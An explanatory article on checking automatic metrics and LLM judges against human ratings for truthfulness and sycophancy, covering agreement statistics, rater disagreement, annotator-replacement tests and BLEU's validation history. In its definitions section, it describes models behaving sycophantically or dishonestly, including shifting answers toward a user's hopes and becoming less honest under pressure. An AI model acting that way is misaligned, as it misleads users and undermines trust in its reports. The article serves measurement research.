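# Validating automatic metrics of truthfulness and sycophancy against human judgement

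## What it means to check an automatic metric against human judgement

Researchers test a language model by scoring its answers to a large set of questions. People can read a few hundred answers with care but rarely the tens of thousands that a full test produces, so software does most of the scoring. A proxy metric is an automatic score that researchers use in place of a human judgement that is too slow or costly to collect every time. Researchers usually trust a proxy metric because it agreed with people on a sample. The labels those people gave are called the human reference, and comparing the metric's scores with them is called a meta-evaluation because it evaluates the metric itself.

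Automatic metrics are widely used in place of human judgement because they save time and money. RAND, the American research organisation, found that a language model grading from a single rubric sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. NAAIMES, an international network of AI testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, accepts automatic scoring in its official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), provided that evaluators validate it against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can score easily over the property they care about.

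### Three hundred labels and ten thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 10,000 factual questions. An automatic grader labels all the answers, and people have time to label a random sample of 300. The grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. These rates come from a worked example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), but the counts below are invented.

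| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 162 | 36 | 198 |
| Grader: incorrect | 18 | 84 | 102 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

The grader and the humans agree on 246 answers, or 82%. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement that the label frequencies would produce by chance, is 0.62, conventionally described as "substantial". Many papers would stop here and report the grader's score on the full set, about 66% correct with a margin of error of one percentage point.

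That report would be wrong by about six points, since the humans found 60% correct. Its narrow margin of error accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for the grader's mistakes, and the error from those mistakes does not shrink as the number of answers grows. The 300 human labels alone support a less precise but sounder estimate of 60%, plus or minus 5.5 points.

The other 9,700 automatic labels do add something. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth, once a statistical correction has removed the grader's bias:

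effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels, N the total number of answers, and ρ the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. In the invented case ρ² is about 0.39, so combining the 300 human labels with ten thousand automatic ones gives about the same precision as 480 human labels alone. The margin falls from 5.5 points to about 4.4.

All of this assumes that the humans were right. Lee and colleagues say openly that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth. That assumption is harmless for arithmetic but much less safe for the three properties that matter here.

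### Truthfulness, honesty and sycophancy

*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for AI speech, defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. The second definition applies only so far as anyone can attribute beliefs to the system. A system that states nothing meets both definitions, so evaluators usually score informativeness as well.

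An answer can be true without being honest, or honest without being true. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia whenever someone asks it neutrally, its answer is false but honest. If a user then tells the model that his boss wants to hear "Canberra", and it answers "Canberra" while still naming Sydney in every neutral conversation, that answer is true but dishonest.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or deferring to the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. A response can be sycophantic without saying anything false. For example, a user who has decided to put her savings into a café might ask whether cafés can make good money. The model truthfully replies that many do and that owners often love the work, but leaves out the risk of failure, which it would have mentioned to a neutral enquirer. This answer is sycophantic under the rule that Li, Barry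 and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hope, and the response must shift towards it. The shift must also damage the answer's epistemic quality, for instance by dropping relevant alternatives, so warmth alone does not count.

A wrong answer on a truthfulness test can come from ignorance or dishonesty, and the usual tests do not separate the two (*Representation Engineering*, 2023). *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured them separately in 27 models. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A developer who used accuracy as a measure of honesty would have mistaken this decline in honesty for an improvement.

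The properties also differ in what a human rater needs to label them. For truthfulness, the answer and a good encyclopedia may be enough. For sycophancy, the rater needs the conversation and often some idea of what the model would have said without the user's cue. For honesty, the rater needs the model's belief, which nobody can observe directly. Ren and colleagues estimate it by asking the model about the same fact several times without pressure and checking that the answers are consistent. An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted or trained to label another model's output, then extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The researchers relabelled the judge's steps by hand for 150 examples, and the resulting verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. That is decent evidence that the judge reads responses correctly, but relabelling cannot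 show whether a consistent answer to a neutral question is a belief.

Sycophancy researchers have often not checked their metrics against human judgement. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the work they reviewed, but no study that measured how people perceive it. That has begun to change. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated conversations directly, and their ratings split into three dimensions, which were uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

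### The kinds of metric

The oldest proxies count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer written in advance. They take little compute and always give the same answer the same score, but they can give similar scores to answers with opposite meanings, such as "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe", which share nearly all their words.

A trained scorer is a model that learns from human labels to predict new ones. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) trained one in *TruthfulQA* on answers that people had marked true or false. An LLM judge often works from written instructions without this training. These judges track people's stylistic preferences well, but Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Labels* that their accuracy is much less clear where correctness matters more than style.

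Multiple choice avoids having to grade free text. The model picks a letter, or the evaluator computes how much probability the model gives to the true options. Software is unlikely to misread a letter, so the remaining question is whether the option a model picks predicts what it would write in its own words.

Work on sycophancy often compares paired prompts. The evaluator asks the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's opinion or objection attached, and counts how often the answer moves towards the user. Because the score depends on comparing the two answers, checking single answers cannot fully validate it. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark that compares objections raised before the model answers with objections raised after. At the benchmark's two weaker strengths of objection, only the early version names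 an answer for the model to adopt, and naming one raised the rate of agreement by 14 to 50 percentage points. Since the wording changes along with the timing, the comparison of timing would mislead even if a judge labelled every response correctly.

### How a validation runs

The check starts with a sample of outputs that resemble those the metric will later score, and the simplest way to get one is to draw at random. The developer of an LLM judge also needs to keep these outputs separate from the ones used to tune it. Arawjo applies this rule even to informal tinkering, because anyone who looks at where the judge disagrees with people and then adjusts the prompt has fitted the judge to the sample, and its measured error will be too low.

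The next step is to write the rubric, the rules for labelling. It has to settle ambiguous cases before labelling starts, such as whether "I don't know" counts as truthful or whether a polite opening counts as flattery. Human raters and the judge often work from the same text. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of AI-generated scientific hypotheses, gave its human raters the exact prompt that the judge had received. This keeps the comparison fair, but if the rubric doesn't capture the property being measured, the humans and the judge will both miss it and still agree with each other.

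Then one person, or preferably several, labels the sample without seeing the metric's labels or anyone else's. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) is a real study close to the invented case. It examines how models respond when users disagree with them. An LLM judge labelled all the responses, an expert labelled 320 of them, sampled across models, tasks and types of challenge, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of those 320.

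Because raters disagree, researchers need a rule for combining their labels into one reference. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, took a majority vote and brought in a third annotator where needed. *Tiny Moves* used a stricter rule, counting an error only if both raters flagged it. If two raters each flag 20 answers out of 100, with 12 flagged by both, the strict rule yields 12 errors, while counting every answer flagged by either rater yields 28. An automatic judge that flags 20 answers would seem to flag too many under the first rule and too few under the second.

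The researcher then computes agreement between the metric and the human reference, which is hard to interpret without knowing how well humans agree with each other. In the epistemic-authority study, kappa on the main label was 0.52 between judge and expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The judge was about as good as a second expert, on a distinction that experts find hard to draw. Some researchers treat human agreement as a ceiling, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls it the "practical ceiling" for scoring on subjective rubrics. But a metric can exceed it. Gupta and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.70 between their judge and the majority of four annotators, against an average of 0.63 between pairs of annotators. This can happen because the majority judgement of four annotators is less variable than a single annotator's judgement.

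Which label the researcher checks also matters. Many pipelines combine several automatic decisions into one verdict. If five steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time. For that reason, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had raters check the final labels used to compute its headline numbers, instead of relying on checks of the separate steps.

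### What the metric may then be used for

The last step is to decide what the metric will be used for. The common practice of reporting a single agreement figure is most harmful at this step, because a metric can agree well with human judgement on single outputs (item level) but poorly on the average scores or ranking of whole models (system level), or the reverse.

Labelling individual answers, for instance to warn a user that one is false, is the most demanding use because errors cannot cancel out. In the table above, the grader is wrong on 18% of answers from a model that is right 60% of the time. If the same grader, with the same error rates on correct and incorrect answers, judged a model that is right 90% of the time, it would mark 160 of every 1,000 answers as incorrect. Of those 160, 90 would be correct, so more than half of the warnings would be false alarms. Anyone who plans to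 act on single labels therefore needs to know how often each kind of label is right for the model being graded.

Even a grader that makes many errors can still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model. The gaps between models shrink, but their order stays the same. The order can change when the error rates differ between models. Suppose a second model is right only 55% of the time, but writes its wrong answers so fluently that the grader catches half of them instead of 70%. The grader will then score it at 72%, above the better model's 66%. Milder distortions occur in practice. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge rated outputs from GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and outputs from Claude models 0.16 points higher. The order stayed the same, but the gap between the two families was 0.29 in the judge's ratings, compared with 0.12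 in the human ratings.

Item-level agreement gives little protection against this. Arawjo constructs a case with synthetic data in which a writing tool improves text by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens it, while the judge scores longer text higher. The judge's scores show no difference, although its agreement with the human labels is 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one of his simulations with yes-or-no labels, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a spurious difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the rate should be 5%. Arawjo concludes that nobody should ever compare systems on raw judge scores. In his control runs, an unbiased judge produced false alarms only at the normal rate, but a researcher cannot tell from a high kappa whether her judge is biased.

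So a ranking needs human labels on answers from every model in it, or at least from enough of them to show that the metric's errors are similar across models. The 300 labels behind *AMA-Bench* are all for answers by one model, GPT-5.2. The judge's accuracy of 92.67% is good evidence that it can grade that model's answers, but weak evidence that it can rank several models. *AMA-Bench* also compares its judge with four others, but on the same 300 answers, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the judge is on other models' answers. Spreading 300 labels over ten models would leave 30 for each, the minimum that Arawjo recommends.

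Estimating a rate, such as the share of answers that are false, is different again. Here a grader with many item-level errors can still be useful, because what matters is how the two kinds of error balance. Write θ for the true share of correct answers, q₁ for the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and q₀ for the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Lee and colleagues give the share that the grader will mark correct, on average, as

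(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

With the error rates in the table, this is 0.6θ + 0.3. A model that is right 75% of the time scores 75%, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel. Weaker models score too high (a true rate of 50% becomes 60%) and stronger ones too low (90% becomes 84%). A researcher who knows q₀ and q₁ can undo this distortion. Subtracting 0.3 from the grader's 66% and dividing by 0.6 gives the 60% that the humans found. For this use, the human labels must provide a good estimate of the two error rates on answers like the ones being counted. The correction also breaks down as the grader approaches guessing, because q₀ + q₁ − 1 approaches zero and dividing by it magnifies small errors in the estimates.

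## How agreement between a metric and human raters is measured

Researchers have many ways to turn the paired labels or scores from a validation into a single number, and these numbers can differ widely on the same data.

### Agreement on labels

Suppose two raters, who may be two people or a person and an LLM judge, each mark 100 responses as sycophantic or not. Raw agreement is the share of responses on which their labels match:

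raw agreement = (both yes + both no) / all responses

Raw agreement is high for almost any pair of raters when one label is rare. If two raters each mark 10 of 100 responses as sycophantic and only 5 of their choices match, raw agreement is still 90%, because they both marked 5 responses and both left 85 unmarked. Two raters who each picked 10 responses at random would agree on about 82%.

Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

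κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach if they kept their label frequencies but assigned labels at random. For yes/no labels, p_e is the product of the two raters' "yes" rates plus the product of their "no" rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

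| | Sycophancy rare | Sycophancy in half |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark it | 5 | 45 |
| Only one rater marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 85 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Kappas from data sets with different label frequencies are not comparable. Suppose two raters each label 90% of responses correctly, whatever the true label, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the responses are sycophantic, but only 0.39 if a tenth are. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, because half of the responses that one rater calls sycophantic are labeled not sycophantic by the other. But a fixed threshold, such as the convention that 0.61 and above is "substantial" agreement, would accept these raters on one benchmark and reject them on another.

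Raw agreement and kappa treat the two raters alike. Precision and recall treat the human labels as correct and describe the metric's errors separately:

precision = both yes / metric yes
recall = both yes / human yes

For the 300 graded answers above, the grader's precision at finding incorrect answers is 84/102, or 82%, and its recall is 84/120, or 70%. Many papers combine the two in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three depend on which label the researcher is looking for. For example, the same grader's recall for correct answers is 90%.

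Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. If n people rate an item and n_j of them choose label j, the share of rater pairs that agree on it is

Σ n_j (n_j − 1) / (n (n − 1))

If two raters label an item "yes" and one labels it "no", one of the three pairs of raters agrees. The average share of agreeing pairs over all items replaces p_o, and the sum of the squared overall label frequencies replaces p_e.

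### Agreement on scores and rankings

On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa counts each disagreement by its squared size, so a gap of four points weighs sixteen times as much as a gap of one:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed mean squared gap) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

Correlations drop the requirement that the scores match at all. Pearson's r measures how close the pairs of scores x and y come to a straight line:

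r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)² )

Spearman's ρ is the same formula applied to ranks, so it measures only whether the two sets of scores rise together. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of items and counts the pairs that both raters put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

These statistics can differ widely for the same judge. Suppose people give a quarter of the responses each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge always scores one point higher. Raw agreement is zero, plain kappa is −0.23 and weighted kappa is 0.71. All three correlations are 1, if Kendall's is computed in the form that adjusts for ties. The judge ranks the responses exactly as people do, but it gives half of them a score of 4 or more, while people give only a quarter that score. Correlation alone does not reveal this offset.

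To compare whole models, researchers average each model's metric scores and human scores, then compute the correlation between the two sets of averages. A single very bad model can push a Pearson correlation close to 1, as machine translation researchers found early on. Pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that the metric and the humans put in the same order, is easier to interpret. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a metric that reverses 5 of them has a pairwise accuracy of 89%. Without ties, pairwise accuracy carries the same information as Kendall's τ, which here is 35/45, or 0.78.

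How much a high rank correlation tells us depends on what the ranking is compared with. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge check 26 models for harmful social behaviour such as flattery. Replacing the judge with either of two models from other companies hardly changed the ranking (a Spearman correlation of at least 0.96). But all three judges could share a bias, and checking for that requires a comparison with people, which Huang and colleagues ran separately.

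### A reliability claim that did not survive

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) studied sycophancy in eight variants of Google's Gemini models. One of the variants acted as judge and scored 8,830 responses from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal. The refusal score was also used as a yes/no measure of whether the model had gone along with the user. Five people then rated 73 of the responses.

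The first version of the paper reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 among three of these raters and cited it as proof that the property was well defined. The revised version withdraws the figure because Keough could not reproduce it from his own data. The figure seems to have come from an early draft that used three raters' labels for 18 responses and left out a fourth rater, who agreed with none of the others.

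Mean kappa between pairs of raters is 0.58 on whether a response was sycophantic (yes or no). That average omits one of the ten pairs, in which a rater gave the same label to all 18 shared responses. It falls to 0.52 if the missing pair counts as zero. On the 1–5 sycophancy scale, mean pairwise kappa is 0.21. A finer scale can be expected to lower kappa somewhat, especially if the kappa is unweighted, but 0.21 still means the raters agreed little on how sycophantic a response was, which is the quantity the paper is about.

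The judge also agreed with human raters more closely on its verdicts than on its scores. Its verdict matched the human consensus on 96% of the 73 responses, with a kappa of 0.78. Its sycophancy scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.23 with the average human scores. Near misses don't explain this low correlation, because Spearman depends only on the order of the scores. Keough warns readers to treat the kappa as evidence about the verdict, not the severity scores.

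Even for the verdict, the kappa of 0.78 is imprecise. The humans found 9 positive cases among the 73 responses, and the judge caught 6 of them with no false alarms. If it had missed two more, kappa would have been 0.58. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00, or from mediocre to perfect agreement. A judge that never flagged anything would have matched the humans on 88% of the responses.

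### How many labels are enough

Keough obtained his interval by bootstrapping. In this method, the researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled items, with replacement, and recomputes the statistic. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a quick estimate, the margin of error on raw agreement is about 1.96 × √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n), and dividing it by 1 − p_e gives a rough margin for kappa. In both columns of the table above, the margin on raw agreement is about 6 points. The margin on kappa is 0.12 when sycophancy is common and 0.33 when it is rare, so the true kappa in the rare case, estimated at 0.44, could easily be 0.15 or 0.75.

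The number of rare cases therefore matters more than the total. Keough's judge has a recall of 67%, but with only 9 cases to find, the true figure could be between about 35% and 88%. A researcher can oversample likely positives, but this changes the label frequencies in the sample, which changes both kappa and precision. The researcher then has to weight the sample back to the original frequencies before reporting either measure for the full set.

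Similar items carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Keough's responses all come from 350 prompts, which he gave to every model under three sets of instructions. He calculates that the 8,830 responses carry as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. A bootstrap on data like these should resample prompts, keeping all the responses to each one together, because resampling individual responses makes the confidence interval too narrow.

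LLM judges also add noise. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documented that judges were inconsistent with themselves on several text-generation tasks. A common remedy is to have the judge vote three times and average the votes. To test how much this helps, Keough had three more judges score 1,200 of the responses three times each and compared their votes with those of the original judge. About a third of the variation in the votes was noise, meaning it did not come from differences between the responses. Roughly half of this noise came from variation between repeated votes by the same judge. The other half came from differences between judges, which averaging one judge's votes does not reduce.

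### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

For a yes/no label, a short calculation shows how a metric can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Let one rater be right with probability p and another with probability q, and let their errors be independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When raters label items true or false and make their mistakes independently, two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items. A judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with either of them on 77%. Human mistakes lower both figures, but the judge makes fewer mistakes than a second person would. Even a perfect judge would agree with each person only 80% of the time, so agreement well short of 100% does not prove that a judge is bad.

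The choice of reference can also make a judge look better than people when it isn't. If three such raters vote, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A fourth person of the same ability would agree with that majority on 74% of items, but any two of the four would agree on only 68%. Many papers compare a judge's agreement with the majority to the average agreement between two people, which in this case favors the judge by six points. A fair comparison uses a person's agreement with a majority that doesn't include their own vote.

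All of this depends on independent errors. If the raters tend to be wrong about the same items, the formula gains a term:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c

where c is the covariance between one rater's being right and the other's being right. In the extreme case, both people are fooled by the same 20% of answers, perhaps because those answers are fluent and confident. They then agree on everything while being right only 80% of the time. A judge that falls for the same answers agrees with them 100% of the time, and a judge that sees through them agrees 80% of the time. The meta-evaluation would choose the worse judge, and more raters of the same kind would only make the choice look firmer. High agreement between people is evidence of accuracy only if there is some reason to think that they don't share their mistakes.

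Keough's panel was not well suited to provide such a reason. He was one of the five raters, three of the five were members of his family, and he describes the panel as a consistency check rather than independent ground truth. The ratings also show that people can share an interpretation of the task that differs from the judge's. The human raters' scores for refusing the user and not flattering the user were strongly correlated (0.71), while the judge's scores for the same responses were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Agreement statistics cannot determine which interpretation is right.

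### Items with more than one defensible label

Raters sometimes disagree without any of them being mistaken, although the discussion so far has treated each item as having one correct label that careless or mistaken raters might miss. A majority vote hides this disagreement because it gives a 3–2 split the same label as a unanimous 5–0 vote. A judge that sides with the two raters in the minority is then penalized as much as one that contradicts all five. Researchers can at least report agreement separately for unanimous and divided items.

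Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace part of the problem to how researchers ask the question. Most rating tasks are forced-choice, so a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one. They propose an alternative, the response set, in which the rater marks every option she considers reasonable. They split the variation in forced-choice labels into three parts: real differences in how people interpret the item, slips of attention, and people's habits for choosing between options that seem equally good.

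Suppose a user shares a poem, and the model praises it warmly before listing its faults. Every rater thinks the response could reasonably be labeled sycophantic or not, but most answer "no" when forced to choose. A judge that also accepts both labels, but tends to output "yes" when forced to choose, is marked wrong. A judge that accepts only "no" is marked right, even though every rater considers "yes" reasonable too. Forced-choice labels don't show whether a rater would accept both answers, so an even split may mean that half the raters are firmly on each side or that all of them would accept either label.

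Forced-choice ratings can lead researchers to select a worse judge. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, though the typical gap was smaller. On a yes/no task, researchers can fix this by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Without that option, the problem carries over to estimators that combine human and automatic labels, because these usually treat a single human label per item as correct.

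### Testing whether a judge may replace an annotator

The statistics above don't determine how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) replaces an arbitrary threshold with a test of whether the judge represents a group of human annotators about as well as one of the group's members does. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

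The researcher leaves out one annotator and, for each item, measures how well that person's label matches the labels of the others. She does the same for the judge's label. This gives two rates: ρ_f, the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and ρ_h, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both. The judge beats this annotator if a significance test supports

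ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the fact that human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The researcher repeats the comparison for each annotator, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of them. Because the person left out is not part of the reference, the judge gets no head start from the majority.

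The allowance is generous, however. With ε at 0.2, a judge with a ρ_f of 0.75 can beat an expert with a ρ_h of 0.90, given enough items. A judge that "may replace an annotator" is therefore good enough for its price, but not necessarily as good as the annotator. Results also vary within a single task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed when asked about colour but struggled when asked about shape.

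A more serious limit follows from a theorem in the same paper. For categorical labels, the judge that scores best on this test always predicts the annotators' majority vote. If the majority is wrong about an item, a judge that gives the true answer scores lower than one that repeats the error. The test can show that a judge is a good stand-in for these annotators, but not that their labels are correct.

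The original test also requires the same annotators to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares agreement within the all-human panel to agreement within the panel that includes the judge. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and allows missing labels and ordered scales. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. Across 18 models and 20 data sets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations under the default prompt, and about 100 items were often enough to determine whether a judge passed.

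In 49 of those 71 cases, the panel with the judge agreed more than the panel of people alone. The formula for independent errors predicts this for a judge that is more accurate than a typical annotator, but a judge that shares the annotators' errors would produce the same result. One data set of small photographs with known contents allowed a direct check of the test. Eight of the nine judge set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging evidence for tasks like naming the animal in a picture, where people are right 94% of the time, but much weaker evidence for tasks on which most raters make the same mistake. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits every test built on human labels.

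The test also requires a minimum level of human agreement. It tolerates more loss as human disagreement grows, so a judge that answers at random can pass once agreement drops below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test unless agreement is at least 0.2. The sycophancy scale in *The Granularity Gap*, with a mean kappa of 0.21, would barely qualify, and a pass there would mean only that the judge is comparable to raters who hardly agree with each other. Both tests also pool the items from all models, so a judge could pass and still favour one model's answers over another's.

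## Machine translation: how metrics were validated and where the validation failed

Researchers in machine translation have checked automatic metrics against human ratings since the early 2000s, and every year since 2007 in a public contest. Scoring translations is like grading a language model's answers, because a sentence has many acceptable translations and nobody can list them all in advance.

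### BLEU and its first validation

In 2002, human evaluation of a translation system could take weeks or months, but developers wanted to know the effect of each day's changes. *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, proposed a faster and cheaper substitute that counts the short runs of words a system's output shares with one or more reference translations.

For each length from one to four words, the software takes all the runs of that length in the output and finds the share that also occur in a reference. It credits a repeated run only as often as the run occurs in a single reference. Without this limit, an output consisting of "the" seven times would score 7/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat". With the limit it scores 2/7. The four shares, p₁ to p₄, are then combined in a geometric mean, and a brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of output that is shorter than the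 reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. Suppose the reference is "the minister said that the talks would resume on Monday", and three systems produce these invented translations:

- A: "the minister said that talks would resume on Monday"
- B: "the minister said that the talks would not resume on Monday"
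- C: "negotiations will restart on Monday according to the minister"

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 9/9 | 10/11 | 4/9 |
| Two-word runs | 7/8 | 8/10 | 2/8 |
| Three-word runs | 5/7 | 6/9 | 0/7 |
| Four-word runs | 3/6 | 4/8 | 0/6 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0 |

The translation with the opposite meaning scores highest, and the correct paraphrase scores zero. Papineni and colleagues did not expect BLEU to be right about single sentences. They recommended adding up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, and argued that sentence-level errors would cancel out in comparisons because BLEU treats all systems similarly. This is the same condition as in the invented grader example, where the ranking stayed correct despite many errors as long as every model had the same error rates.

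"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" tested the metric on five sets of English translations of Chinese news. Three came from commercial programs and two from human translators, one of them a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers, none of them professional translators, rated 250 translations from 1 to 5. BLEU scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

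These figures are less impressive than they look. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.96 from five points runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The programs had BLEU scores between 0.05 and 0.09 and the human translators 0.19 and 0.26, so much of the correlation reflects the gap between people and the weak software of the time. The English speakers judged only the readability and fluency of the translations. The Chinese speakers, who could compare the translations with the source, found no significant difference between the two human translators, although one had a BLEU score a third higher than the other's. Stronger evidence for BLEU is that it ranked the two closest programs in the same order as both groups of raters did.

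### First with people, sixth with BLEU

The assumption that BLEU treats all systems similarly failed in a 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the American standards institute. Of seven Arabic-to-English entries, the one that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn investigated the case in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced the top-ranked entry by choosing among machine-made phrases and editing the result. The other six were statistical systems of one type, trained on the same texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU.

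For example, a reference translation said that Iran's foreign minister "would boycott" a conference, and it used the word "meddling". The edited entry used "will not attend" and "interfering" and got no credit for either. Another system garbled the sentence so badly that the boycott disappeared, yet its output shared 27 single words with the references, against 24 for the edited entry. Two judges gave the edited version 5 and 4 out of 5 for meaning and the garbled one 3 and 2.

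Across the seven entries, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the human ratings for meaning (R² = 0.14), but 87% without the edited entry. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that BLEU is valid only for comparing similar systems, and tested this on French. They compared Systran, a commercial translator built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system trained on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each, along with sentences from a fully trained statistical system, and rated Systran far higher than would be expected from its BLEU score.

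They also calculated how little BLEU constrains word order. If an output has k words and b two-word runs that match a reference translation, cutting it wherever a run doesn't match gives k − b pieces, which can be rearranged in (k − b)! ways without lowering the score. One 18-word sentence with 10 matches has 40,320 such orderings, most of them nonsense. They still considered BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of one type, but not for comparing systems built on different principles.

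### The yearly contest between metrics

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) made this kind of check routine. Each year research groups submit translation systems, the organisers collect human ratings of the output, and metric developers submit their metrics' scores for the same output. The organisers then measure how well each metric agrees with the human ratings.

In the 2019 contest, which was typical, raters moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well a translation expressed the meaning of the source or of a reference. The organisers used planted control items to identify and remove unreliable raters, rescaled each remaining rater's scores so that strict and lenient raters counted alike, and averaged the scores for each system. Most systems received between 1,500 and 2,500 ratings.

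For each language pair, the organisers computed the correlation between the systems' average human scores and their metric scores. They switched from Spearman's rank correlation to Pearson's in 2014 because Spearman's heavily penalised metrics for swapping two systems that people could barely tell apart. They then compared the metrics using the Williams test, which checks whether two correlations with the same human scores differ significantly. Every metric that no other metric significantly beat counted as a winner, so a language pair could have several winners, and winning did not prove that a metric was the best.

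### How one bad system produces a high correlation

In 2019, correlations with human judgement above 0.8 were normal for metrics that used a reference. But when the organisers recomputed them for only the best systems in each language pair, the correlations fell in 7 of 18 pairs, and when only four systems were left, they were close to zero or negative. This was worrying because researchers mostly use metrics to compare good systems.

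Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that part of the drop was an artefact. A correlation over four systems of similar quality is very unstable. For German–English, BLEU had a perfect positive correlation with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, and a perfect negative correlation for those ranked first to fourth. When they kept the number of systems constant and moved from the worst systems to the best, they found no consistent decline in correlation. The data were not enough to determine whether metrics work less well on good systems.

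Their more serious finding concerned the high correlations over all systems. A single very bad system can produce one on its own, as in these invented scores:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 33 |
| B | 71 | 29 |
| C | 72 | 34 |
| D | 73 | 31 |
| E | 74 | 32 |
| F | 40 | 12 |

Pearson's r is 0.97 over all six systems but exactly 0 over the first five. Among those five, the metric orders only 5 of the 10 pairs correctly, the number expected by chance. It can therefore distinguish the very poor sixth system from the others, but it can't rank the other five.

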